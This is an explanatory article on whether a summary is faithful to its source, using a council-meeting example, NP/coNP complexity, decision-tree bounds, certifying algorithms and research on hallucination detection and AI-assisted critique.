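# Showing that a summary is unfaithful versus certifying that it is faithful

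## What would show that a summary is faithful or unfaithful?

A summary is faithful when everything in it comes from the document it summarises. The term comes from research on automatic summarisation, where a program, now usually a large language model, turns a long document into a short text. The result reads fluently but sometimes misreports the document or adds things to it, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defined a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, and later work has adopted this definition.

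The word "any" in the definition makes it easier to show that a summary is unfaithful than to show that it is faithful. A reader can show that a summary is unfaithful by putting one bad statement next to the passage it conflicts with. Finding no bad statements doesn't show that the summary is faithful unless the reader has closely checked every statement in it.

### A council meeting in five claims

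Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

> On 4 May the council met with seven of its nine members present. It approved a library budget of £2.1 million and postponed the vote on parking charges to June.

A program condenses it to: "The council met on 4 May. It unanimously approved the £2.1 million library budget and also approved parking charges." (A real document would run to pages. This one is short so that the whole comparison fits in view.)

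The newspaper report is the *source*, the document being summarized. A *claim* is one statement in the summary that a checker can compare with the source, and this summary contains five.

| | Claim | Relevant words in the source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council met on 4 May | "On 4 May the council met" | supported |
| 2 | It approved the library budget | "approved a library budget" | supported |
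| 3 | The budget was £2.1 million | "of £2.1 million" | supported |
| 4 | It approved parking charges | "postponed the vote on parking charges to June" | contradicted |
| 5 | The library vote was unanimous | none | unsupported |

A claim is *supported* if the source states or implies it. For example, the report states that seven of nine members were present, so a claim that two were absent would be supported. A claim is *contradicted* if the source states or implies its negation. Claim 4 is contradicted because a council that has put off a vote until June has not approved the charges in May. A claim is *unsupported* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Claim 5 is unsupported because the report is equally consistent with a 7–0 vote and a 4–3 vote on the library. A summary is *unfaithful* if it contains at least one contradicted or unsupported claim, and *faithful* otherwise.

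*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) expresses support and contradiction with ⊨, the logical symbol for implication. A source D supports a statement s when D ⊨ s, and contradicts it when D ⊨ ¬s, where ¬s is the negation of s. Neither holds for an unsupported statement.

Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, but defines them in two ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, a widely used 2022 overview, defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination as one that cannot be verified from the source. If an article reports that the American regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying that the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination, while a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions,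 is extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues had earlier defined an intrinsic error as one that misuses material from the document, whether or not the document contradicts the result. One of their examples calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article neither confirms nor contradicts. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this ambiguity.

### Faithful, true and complete

These verdicts depend on the newspaper report, not on what happened in the council chamber. Suppose the official minutes record a 7–0 vote on the library. Claim 5 would then be true, but it would still be unsupported because the report contains no evidence for it. Maynez and colleagues call such additions factual hallucinations. One summary in their study correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article does not give the year. They were willing to accept such additions where they improve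 a summary, but noted that researchers did not agree on this. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts correct facts as errors if the source lacks them, and the definitions above follow that stricter rule.

The difference matters when deciding what a checking program should look for. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both standards for a related task, comparing a program's answer to a question with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual correctness standard, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. If the minutes record a 7–0 vote, Claim 5 would fail the first standard but pass the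 second.

Whether a document supports a statement can depend on what the reader already knows. Ding and colleagues discuss a summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament, when the document mentions only green jackets. Only readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will see support for the claim. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class, for statements that follow from the document only when it is combined with world knowledge. Under the strict rule, these statements are unsupported. They treat knowledge of the language, however, as part of the background to every document. Without it, nobody could infer "did not approve" from "postponed the vote".

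A summary can be faithful to a source that is wrong. If the newspaper misprinted the date and the council actually met on 5 May, then "4 May" is the faithful claim, and a summary that corrects it to 5 May without saying so is unfaithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies this rule in its annotation instructions for documents that may contain a deliberate false claim. A summary is labelled "faithful" only if it keeps the claim's original meaning and strength and adds no correction, and a softened version of the claim gets a separate label. This test is stricter than asking whether the source implies the summary, because a stronger statement usually implies a weaker one.

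Faithfulness also does not require a summary to cover everything. The council summary is no less faithful for leaving out the attendance. Peisakhovsky and colleagues do not treat a missing detail as an inconsistency, and *FineSurE* (2024), a framework for grading summaries with language models, scores completeness (whether the summary includes all the key facts) separately from faithfulness. "The council met on 4 May" is a faithful but nearly useless summary of the report. An empty summary would also be faithful, because it contains no unsupported claims.

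### One passage against a full list

A reviewer can show that the council summary is unfaithful by pointing to claim 4 and the words "postponed the vote on parking charges to June". Together these are a *witness*, evidence that lets a checker confirm that a specific claim is unfaithful. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the witness or look at claims 1, 2, 3 and 5. Claim 5 would also make the summary unfaithful, but no single passage proves that the source doesn't support it. This source has only two sentences, so a checker can read them both and confirm that the support is missing, but that is harder to prove with a long source.

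If claims 4 and 5 are deleted, the remaining three are correct and the summary is faithful, but no single matching passage can show this. A reviewer who has matched only claims 1 and 2 with the source hasn't checked the budget. If the summary had wrongly put it at £1.2 million, the results of both her checks would have been the same. She needs a *certificate*, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm that the whole summary is faithful. The simplest kind is a list that pairs each claim with the passage that supports it, as in the first three rows of the table, along with some assurance that the list includes every claim.

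The witness against claim 4 would still show that the original summary is unfaithful if we added twenty correct claims to its five. But if we added even one true claim to the corrected version, the certificate would no longer cover the whole summary.

Behind this lies a difference in logical form:

- **Faithful:** for every claim in the summary, some part of the source supports it.
- **Unfaithful:** there is a claim in the summary that no part of the source supports.

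A "part" may be several passages taken together. Each line is the exact negation of the other, and in the negation "for every" turns into "there is". Valjakka and colleagues write the second line as ∃c: R ⊭ c, "there is a claim c that the reference R does not support". A contradicted claim satisfies something simpler still: there is a claim, and there is a part of the source, such that the one conflicts with the other. Two quotations therefore suffice. (This takes for granted that the source does not contradict itself. If it did, one passage could support a claim that another passage rules out. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from their collection.)

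Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, express the same rule in arithmetic. Each unit of a summary scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and the summary's score is the minimum of these. They use sentences as units, but the rule also works for claims. The claims in the council summary score 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.6. If an editor corrects claim 4 but overlooks claim 5, the average rises to 0.8, but the minimum stays at 0 because one error remains.

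### Flags, passes and their errors

Both people and programs check summaries for faithfulness. A *detector* is an automatic system that judges whether a summary, or a single claim in it, is faithful to the source. A *flag* is a verdict, from a detector or a human reviewer, that a claim or summary is unfaithful. A *pass* is a verdict that no unfaithful claim was found. Anyone can check a flag if it comes with its witness. The value of a pass without supporting evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

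Two numbers describe how often the verdicts go wrong:

- **Recall on errors** = unfaithful items flagged ÷ all unfaithful items. The unfaithful items that get a pass are *misses*.
- **False alarm rate** = faithful items flagged ÷ all faithful items.

If a detector checks 200 summaries, 40 of which are unfaithful, and flags 30 of the unfaithful ones and 16 of the 160 faithful ones, its recall on errors is 75% (30/40) and its false alarm rate is 10% (16/160). It passes 154 summaries, 10 of which are unfaithful. Neither recall nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false alarm rate, and one that passes everything has no false alarms but 0% recall.

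Recall also depends on whether you count claims or summaries. Suppose claims 4 and 5 of the council summary are both unfaithful, and a detector flags claim 4 but passes claim 5. It has caught one of the two unfaithful claims, so its recall on claims is 50%. But if one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole summary, it has caught the only unfaithful summary, and its recall on summaries is 100%.

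### NP and coNP

Computer scientists have names for questions in which one answer is easier to prove than the other. The names apply to *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions asked about a whole range of inputs, such as "Is this number prime?". Computer scientists judge the difficulty of these problems by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists consider a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion.

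NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proofs need not be easy to find. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, compare this to a crossword, which is much harder to solve than to check once it has been filled in. A standard example is deciding whether a logical formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", can be true. If it can, the proof is an assignment of values that makes it true, which a computer can check by plugging the values in.

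In coNP the no-answers have the short proofs. The standard example asks whether a formula is a tautology, that is, whether it comes out true under every assignment, as "it rained or it did not rain" does. Dawar (2017), in *Complexity Theory*, a Cambridge lecture, points out that a single falsifying assignment proves that a formula is not a tautology, while a yes concerns every assignment there is. With 60 variables there are 2⁶⁰ of them. Arora and Barak's definitions of the two classes differ in one symbol. In both, M is a checking program that runs in polynomial time, and u ranges over strings whose length is polynomial in that of the input x:

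- **NP:** the answer for x is yes ⇔ ∃u: M(x, u) = 1
- **coNP:** the answer for x is yes ⇔ ∀u: M(x, u) = 1

The first line holds if at least one u works as a proof, and the second holds if every u fails as a counterexample. Arora and Barak call a successful u in the first line a certificate and mention that other texts call it a witness. For summaries, it helps to distinguish the two terms, using "witness" for evidence of an error and "certificate" for proof that the summary is faithful.

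Arora and Barak also describe a mistake that students make when trying to prove that no assignment makes a formula true. The student has a machine guess one assignment and accept the formula if that assignment fails. The machine accepts every formula that no assignment makes true, but it also accepts many formulas that some other assignment would make true. A reviewer who picks one claim, finds support for it and declares the whole summary faithful makes the same mistake.

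NP and coNP overlap. Any question that a computer can answer in polynomial time belongs to both, because the checker can ignore the proposed proof and work out the answer itself. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for recognizing tautologies. Arora and Barak write that most researchers believe NP and coNP are different, which would mean that no proof system has short proofs for all tautologies.

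Asking whether a summary is faithful has the same form as asking whether a formula is a tautology. An unfaithful claim corresponds to an assignment that makes the formula false, and the summary is faithful if it contains no such claim. Whether the problem is in coNP depends on how fast the work of checking grows as the summary and the source get longer.

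## Is certifying faithfulness really a coNP problem?

Yes, but this is trivially true if a single claim can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. All the claims can then be checked quickly too, which puts the problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and coNP contains all of P. The comparison with tautologies suggests that certifying a summary is also *coNP-complete*, or one of the hardest problems in coNP. A polynomial-time method for any coNP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in coNP. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete, but whether certifying a summary is too depends on how hard it is to check one claim, and the number of claims hardly matters.

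### Sixty claims and 2⁶⁰ assignments

If a summary makes n claims and checking one of them against the source takes at most t steps, checking them all takes at most n × t steps. The summary's length limits n, so if t is polynomial, the total is too. Both questions start with "for every", but the claims are written out in the summary, so 60 claims need only 60 checks. A formula with 60 variables has 2⁶⁰ assignments, which it doesn't list.

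A longer source adds work, but not explosively. With 300 sentences in the source, comparing each of 60 claims with each sentence takes 18,000 comparisons. If a claim may draw its support from two sentences together, there are 44,850 pairs of sentences and about 2.7 million comparisons. That is tedious for a person and trivial for a computer. (Claims that mislead only in combination are a different matter, because n claims have 2ⁿ combinations.)

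Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true of a program that accepts infinitely many inputs, because some inputs always remain untested. But a summary makes a finite number of claims, so a reviewer can show that it has no errors by checking every claim with a reliable test.

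### One bad claim against n good ones

To see what is left of the asymmetry, we can treat each claim's score of 1 or 0 as a bit. The minimum score is then the logical AND of the bits. The decision tree model from complexity theory counts only how many bits a checker has to read, not how much work it takes to read each one. In this model, the *certificate size* of an answer is the number of bits that someone would have to reveal to prove it.

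Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, give the certificate sizes for OR, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1. A single 1 proves that the OR is 1, but proving that it is 0 takes all n bits. AND is the mirror image:

- **Unfaithful (AND = 0):** 1 bit, any 0.
- **Faithful (AND = 1):** all n bits, because a single hidden bit could be the 0.

These are the sizes of proofs, and finding a proof can take more looks than checking it. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, a draft chapter of their textbook, imagine an adversary who makes up the input as the checker reads it. For AND, the adversary answers "supported" to the first n − 1 looks, whatever order the checker chooses, so the checker can't give a verdict until it has seen the last bit. A checker may therefore need n looks to flag a summary, even though anyone can then confirm the flag with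 one.

Choosing the claims at random doesn't help much. Suppose a checker flips coins to decide where to look, and has to give the right verdict on every summary with a probability of at least 2/3. Buhrman and de Wolf present a short argument, due to Noam Nisan, that puts a floor under the number of looks. Applied to summaries, it runs as follows:

1. On a summary with n supported claims, the checker must pass with a probability of at least 2/3.
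2. Replace claim 17 with an unsupported one. The checker may now pass with a probability of at most 1/3.
3. The two summaries differ only in claim 17, so the checker behaves identically on both unless it looks there. To shift its verdict by 1/3, it must look at claim 17 at least a third of the time.
4. The same is true of every other claim. Adding up the n probabilities gives an average of at least n/3 looks at the faithful summary.

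For 60 claims, that means at least 20 looks on average. A checker can reach 20 by flagging a third of all summaries without reading them and checking a random half of the claims in the rest, though nobody would want to use it. If we also require that the checker never flags a faithful summary, the shift in step 3 grows to 2/3 and the minimum rises to 40 looks.

The argument is about a single hidden error. Checking ten of 60 claims at random finds a single bad claim only 17% of the time, but if ten claims are bad, it finds at least one 86% of the time. Sampling therefore exposes careless summaries fairly well, but it is a poor way to certify a good one.

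The coNP label is partly justified in this model. Arora and Barak compare coNP to the class of functions whose 0-answers have small certificates, which includes AND. They warn that the analogy is inexact. If both answers of a function have certificates of at most k bits, a decision tree can compute it by reading at most k² bits, whereas nobody knows whether every problem in both NP and coNP is in P. The scale also differs, since a "long" certificate here has n bits, which a computer can read very quickly.

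### When one claim is as hard as a tautology

Everything so far assumed a quick check for a single claim. If the source and the summary are written in propositional logic, that assumption probably fails. Take a source with three sentences:

> If the mayor attended, the budget passed. If the deputy attended, the budget passed. The mayor or the deputy attended.

Three facts can each be true or false (the mayor attended, the deputy attended, the budget passed), which gives eight assignments. A source supports a claim, or *entails* it, if the claim is true under every assignment that makes the whole source true. Three assignments make this source true, and the budget passes in all of them, so the source entails "the budget passed". It doesn't entail "the mayor attended", because in one of the three assignments only the deputy attends and the budget passes. Logicians call such an assignment a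 *countermodel*, and a checker can confirm it by plugging it into three sentences.

So the support check contains a second "for every", which ranges over exponentially many truth assignments. *The Complexity of Propositional Implication* (2008) sorts entailment problems by the logical connectives that the formulas may use, and finds that the problem is coNP-complete except for a few restricted sets of connectives. Entailment is at least as hard as recognizing tautologies, because an empty source rules out no assignments and therefore entails exactly the tautologies. A summary with one claim can therefore be as hard to certify as anything in coNP. A summary with 60 claims is no harder, because joining them with "and" turns them into one claim.

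The different verdicts on a claim then need different proofs:

| Verdict | What proves it | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | a derivation covering every assignment that makes the source true | may be very long |
| Contradicted | the same for the claim's negation | may be very long |
| Unsupported | two assignments that make the source true, one with the claim true and one with it false | short |

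In the council example, the contradicted claim had the short proof. The reverse can happen in propositional logic. If the source leaves a claim open, there is a short proof that it does, but a contradicted claim may not have a short proof, because contradicting a claim means entailing its negation, and proofs of entailment can be long.

A reviewer doesn't need the long proof if she only wants to show that the summary is unfaithful. If the source doesn't contradict itself, some assignment makes it true, and any claim it contradicts must be false under that assignment. The assignment is a countermodel, which proves that the source doesn't support the claim. It doesn't show whether the claim is contradicted or merely unsupported, but the summary is unfaithful either way.

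A proof of entailment can be very long. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied whether the whole numbers up to a given limit can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825 (*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, 2024). A colouring takes one bit per number, which is less than a kilobyte. The proof that none exists for 7,825 took almost 200 terabytes, or 68 gigabytes compressed, and a cluster with 800 processor cores needed about two days to solve the problem.

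To restate this as a claim about a source, suppose the source says that somebody has coloured the numbers up to 7,824 without a one-coloured triple. This entails that 7,825 will complete one whichever colour it gets. The source therefore supports that claim, but the only proof Heule and colleagues could offer was a file too large for any person to read. A shorter proof may exist, but Namjoshi and Zuck point out that a guarantee that such proofs always have polynomial length would imply that NP equals coNP.

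Certifying faithfulness is much easier for many texts. *Strong Backdoors for Default Logic* (2016) discusses classes of formulas for which entailment has efficient algorithms. One class, the Horn formulas, covers plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Suppose a source states that seven members attended, that a meeting with seven members has a quorum, and that votes at a meeting with a quorum are valid. A program starts with a list containing the stated fact, applies every rule whose conditions are on the list, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. It can't add more conclusions than there are rules, so it finishes quickly, and the list is also a proof that the votes were valid. The mayor-and-deputy source isn't in this class because it contains an "or".

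A richer language can reverse the asymmetry. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", ranging over domains that may be infinite. Any claim that a source entails in first-order logic has a finite proof, but no program can recognize every claim that the source fails to entail, so a lack of support may have no proof. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the language as well as on the definition of a faithful summary.

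### What readers mean by "the source implies it"

People who check news summaries ask whether a sensible reader of the document would conclude that the claim is true, without considering every possible truth assignment. Such a reader takes a few short steps, most of which rest on the meanings of words, such as the step from "postponed the vote" to "did not approve". The coNP-completeness of propositional entailment is a worst-case result, and newspaper reports very rarely encode graph-colouring problems, so it is a poor guide to how much work it usually takes to check a summary.

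Later text in a document can also remove everyday support for a claim. If a correction at the foot of the page shows that the council approved the library budget only in draft, the sentence that seemed to support the claim no longer does. This can't happen in classical logic, where adding sentences to a source never removes anything it entails, but a reviewer who has found a supporting sentence in a real document may still have to read to the end.

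A more basic obstacle to putting everyday faithfulness in any complexity class is that a decision problem needs a definite yes or no for each input, and readers can disagree about a summary, as with the golfer's green jackets. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how anyone could certify machine-learning models on tasks whose specification is imprecise or incomplete, and summarisation is such a task. We can prove theorems about a formal model of summarisation, but we still have to argue about how well the model fits.

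Automatic detectors trade accuracy for speed. A language model that reads a source and a claim and immediately gives a one-word verdict does only a polynomial amount of computation, so running it on every claim is feasible. But if P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no such detector can be right about every propositional text, since that would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time. Using the detector replaces the question of whether the source entails the claim with the easier question of whether the detector accepts it, and the detector makes an error wherever the two answers differ.

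### Algorithms that prove both answers

A problem can have good proofs for yes and for no. Computer scientists make use of this in *certifying algorithms*, which return some evidence along with each answer so that the user doesn't have to trust the program. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes the arrangement formally. The algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, and a separate checker examines the triple (x, y, w). The checker should be so simple that its correctness is obvious. (In this literature "witness" covers evidence for either answer.)

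Suppose a council wants to divide its members into two committees, but some pairs of members refuse to sit together. If we draw a graph with a point for each member and a line for each refusal, the question is whether the graph is two-colourable. An algorithm in *Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) puts one member in committee A, then puts everyone who refuses to sit with her in B, then puts everyone who refuses to sit with any of those people in A, and so on. If every refusal is between members of different committees, the two lists prove that the division works.

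If two members who refuse to sit together end up in the same committee, the algorithm traces a chain of refusals from each of them back to the nearest member the chains share. Committees alternate along each chain, so the two chains have either an even number of steps each or an odd number each. Adding the refusal between the two members therefore makes a loop of odd length. No one can split an odd loop between two committees, because alternating around it puts the last member in the same committee as the first, and those two refuse to sit together. The smallest such loop is three members who all refuse to sit with each other.

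With 100 members, a proof that a division works is a list of 100 assignments, which the checker has to compare against every refusal. A proof that no division works may involve only three members, although in the worst case the loop runs through 99. Both proofs are fairly small, and the algorithm finds whichever one exists in time proportional to the size of the graph. When the support check is quick, certifying a summary is a problem of this kind, with a short proof of one answer and a longer proof of the other.

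Proving that something is absent sometimes takes more checking than proving that it is present. To show that a road network connects 100 towns, it is enough to point to 99 roads that link them all. If the network is split into two halves, *GraphTrials* (2024) describes the natural evidence as a division of the towns into two groups with no road between them. That division is quick to write down, but confirming it from a table of town pairs can mean looking up 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs to check that none has a road. Arora and Barak show that in such cases no smaller set of table entries is enough. Showing that a long document doesn't support a claim presents a similar problem, because the evidence is the absence of support throughout the document.

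A statement about exponentially many possibilities can have a short proof if someone has found the right theorem. A *matching* in a graph is a set of lines that share no points, and a graph can have exponentially many matchings. To prove that a matching is as large as possible, the algorithm in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* numbers the points so that every line either touches a point numbered 1 or joins two points with the same higher number. No matching can have more lines than there are points numbered 1, plus, for each higher number, half the points with that number, rounded down. For example, if three points are all joined to each other, they can all be numbered 2, and the bound is one line. If the algorithm's matching reaches the bound, it is as large as possible, and nobody needs to check the others.

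No such theorem is known for tours that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. A tour is easy to check, but *GraphTrials* notes that a short proof that no tour exists would be a short certificate for a coNP-complete problem. Namjoshi and Zuck consider the related problem of paths that visit every point without returning to the start. One could prove that no such path exists by listing all paths and showing that each misses a point, but the list would be huge, and one would still have to prove that it was complete. Someone certifying a summary must also show that her list of claims is complete, but that list is short.

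### Human judges and the polynomial hierarchy

The comparison between faithfulness and coNP has a precedent in research on supervising AI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries, to help people notice flaws they might miss. In an appendix, they use an analogy from earlier work on AI debate to explain why critiques are a natural kind of help. They treat the human judge as a computer that runs in polynomial time and the model as one with unlimited computing power, and consider which problems the two can solve together.

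If the model only imitates what people do, it can solve only problems that people can solve by themselves, which correspond to P. If the model proposes answers and people judge them, the pair can solve problems corresponding to NP and coNP, because a judge can recognize a good answer that she couldn't have found. If a second model criticizes the answer and the human judges only the criticism, the solvable problems correspond to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes above P in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Debates with n steps correspond to level n, and debates with no fixed limit correspond to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

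In symbols, let J(D, s, c) = 1 mean that the judge accepts critique c of summary s, given document D. Two questions about summaries then have different forms:

- **Is this summary free of valid critiques?** ∀c: J(D, s, c) = 0
- **Is there a summary free of valid critiques?** ∃s ∀c: J(D, s, c) = 0

Deciding whether a given summary is faithful has the form of a coNP problem. Deciding whether any acceptable summary exists, perhaps one that must also fit on a page and answer a particular query, has the form of a problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the pattern Saunders and colleagues describe. But a problem with either form isn't necessarily hard. If every valid critique consists of one claim and one passage, there are at most as many critiques as pairs of claims and passages, and a patient judge could check them all without a critic. The question about a given summary is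 then in P. A critic is most useful where valid critiques are long or involve reasoning that a judge can follow but wouldn't come up with.

The analogy idealizes the human judge. In complexity theory, the checking program always accepts a correct proof and rejects an incorrect one. A human judge may reject a valid critique because it is subtle, or accept a wrong one because it is well written. Polynomial time also allows the checker more time as the source gets longer, whereas a person may have only an hour. Doubling the length of the source can push the check past that hour, even though the work has only doubled.

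The analogy also assumes a very capable critic. A critic with unlimited power finds a flaw whenever there is one, so its silence would certify the summary. A real model may be silent because it missed the flaw, or because it detected a problem it can't explain. Saunders and colleagues expect such a gap between recognizing flaws and articulating them, and compare it to telling cats from dogs at a glance without being able to say why a particular cat isn't a dog. A flaw that nobody can put into a critique has no witness in the analogy, so the judge will pass the summary.

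### Learning what is true is a different problem

A theorem about hallucination detection might seem to settle this question, because it also implies that errors are easier to handle than their absence. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. One of these sets, K, is the actual truth, but the detector isn't told which. The detector is applied to a language model whose possible outputs form a set G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

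At each step the detector sees one more true statement, may ask whether particular statements are in G, and guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, although it never learns when it has reached that point. In their example the statements are numbers, and each world consists of the multiples of some number. If the even numbers are the true ones, a model that outputs multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, and one that outputs multiples of 3 does. (They add that no detector can succeed on this collection of worlds. That appears to be a slip, since the smallest number the detector sees will eventually be 2, which gives the true world away.)

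Their main result is that a detector can succeed on a collection of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same stream of true statements. By a theorem of Dana Angluin, few collections allow this. Suppose, for example, that a city's buses are numbered from 1, and the numbers either go on forever or stop somewhere. A model asserts, for every number, that a bus with that number exists. The detector receives statements about bus 1, bus 2, bus 3 and so on. If the numbers go on forever, it must eventually conclude that the model is reliable. Once it does, the stream can start repeating old buses, as it would if the last number had come up, and the detector must then reverse its verdict. After that, the stream can introduce a new bus. For every detector, some stream either leaves it with a wrong answer or makes it switch verdicts forever.

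Labelled errors remove the obstacle. Suppose the detector eventually sees every possible statement, each labelled true or false. It can declare that the model hallucinates if a statement labelled false is among the model's outputs, and otherwise declare that it doesn't. If the model hallucinates, one of its false outputs will appear with its label after a finite number of steps, and the verdict will be right from then on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, and take this as one reason why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs.

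This rule has the familiar asymmetry. One false output proves that the model hallucinates, while "does not hallucinate" is only a default that the detector keeps until something refutes it. Under stronger assumptions, a few labels can prove a favourable verdict. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) consider a learner who knows what kind of rule separates the classes. Suppose a detector represents each claim as a point on a plane, and some straight line separates supported claims from the rest. If a new claim falls inside a triangle whose corners are three supported claims, it must be on their side of the line. Those three examples therefore prove that the new claim is supported, as long as the assumption about the line is true.

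For a reviewer checking a summary against its source, K is the set of statements that the source supports, so she can use the source to check each claim. Karbasi and colleagues' detector can't look up whether a statement belongs to K. It also has to judge everything that a model might ever output, which can be an infinite set, while the reviewer has only n claims to test. Karbasi and colleagues put no limit on the detector's computation, so their impossibility result concerns missing information and has no bearing on whether the problem is in P or coNP-complete. The result would matter to a reviewer who had to judge whether the council's vote was unanimous from only a stream of true statements about other meetings.

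## Does every unfaithful claim have a short witness?

Contradicted claims usually have a short witness, like the line about parking charges in the newspaper report. Unsupported claims usually don't, because no single passage shows that support is missing.

### The unanimous vote

The claim that the library vote was unanimous was easy to check against the newspaper report, which had only two sentences. Suppose the source is instead the full minutes of the meeting, which have 300 sentences. A reviewer who quotes "The council approved the library budget" and notes that it gives no count has proved little, because a later sentence might state that nobody opposed the budget. Two sentences might also support the claim together, if one recorded that all four members of the ruling party voted for the budget and the other that the three opposition members present did too. To prove that the claim is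 unsupported, the reviewer has to consider all 300 sentences and what they imply together.

A reviewer who alleges that a summary contradicts its source can give a short proof that she is right. If she alleges instead that the source doesn't support a claim, she has no short proof. But if she is wrong, someone defending the summary can show it by quoting one supporting sentence from the source, such as "Nobody opposed the library budget".

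The minutes might also record that one councillor voted against the budget. That line would contradict the claim, so it would be a witness. Whether "unanimously" has a short witness therefore depends on the rest of the source, and the reviewer can't know until she has read it.

In practice, she might collect every passage about the library budget, perhaps five, and show that none of them reports a unanimous vote. A checker can read five passages quickly but has to trust that there isn't a sixth. Searching the minutes for "library" would miss a passage that refers to the budget only as "the second item on the agenda".

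The table shows what each side needs for this and other kinds of error.

| Accusation | What proves it | What disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the claim ("approved parking charges") | one passage that conflicts with the claim | a later correction in the source, or a reason why the two don't conflict |
| The source doesn't support the claim ("unanimously") | the whole source, with no support anywhere in it | one passage that supports the claim, or a few that do so together |
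| A "no" or "every" claim has an exception ("no side effects were reported") | the exception | a reason why the exception doesn't count |
| The claim depends on outside knowledge ("six wins at the Masters") | the whole source, plus an outside page with the missing fact | a passage in the source that states the missing fact |
| The claim is wrong on one reading | the claim, a passage and an agreed reading of both | another reasonable reading |
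| Supported claims mislead together | the claims, the conclusion that readers draw and a passage that undercuts it | evidence that readers don't draw that conclusion |

### Claims with "no" and "every"

Suppose a summary of a drug trial claims that "no side effects were reported". One line in the trial report, such as "nausea: 2 patients", refutes the claim. Supporting it can take much more work. The reviewer can quote a sentence such as "No patient reported side effects" if the report contains one. Otherwise, she has to read the whole report, and finding no side effects may still not be enough. A report with an empty side effects section supports the claim, but a report that never discusses side effects leaves the question open, because it might not have mentioned them even if they had occurred.

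"Unanimous" is a claim of this kind too, because it means every member present voted in favour. Supporting it requires either a sentence about the vote as a whole or a record of all seven votes.

Even a single exception may take more than one quotation to prove. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could distinguish true from false claims about recent novels, using claims written by people who had read them. One false claim was that none of the writers on a train joined an excursion, because they had to stay for a festival event. To show that a character called Juliet is the exception, one needs evidence both that she is a writer and that she went on the excursion. Claude 3 Opus labelled the claim true after finding a passage about chairs set out for people attending the festival. That passage is consistent with the claim, but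 even many passages about writers who stayed behind could not rule out that another writer went.

A claim can be false because something never happens, even if the claim doesn't contain "no" or "every". For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired readers to check summaries of novels they had already read. One summary said that Patricia, a dead writer's mother, confronts June, the woman who sold the daughter's manuscript. The reader rejected this with the comment "Patricia never confronts June." No passage states this, so the comment rests on the whole novel. Calling the claim contradicted rather than unsupported also requires assuming that the novel would have shown the confrontation if it had happened.

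### How many errors have no witness?

Ding and colleagues collected data that allow a rough estimate. Their dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by language models, each labelled by comparison with its source. As before, D is the source, s is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ and ⊭ mean "implies" and "does not imply". E is everything known about the world outside the source, and E ∪ D combines the two. Their main labels for sentences without straightforward support are:

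- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ ¬s
- **Fabricated:** D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s
- **Out-Dependent:** D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s
- **Ambiguous:** the sentence or the source has several readings, and these lead to different labels

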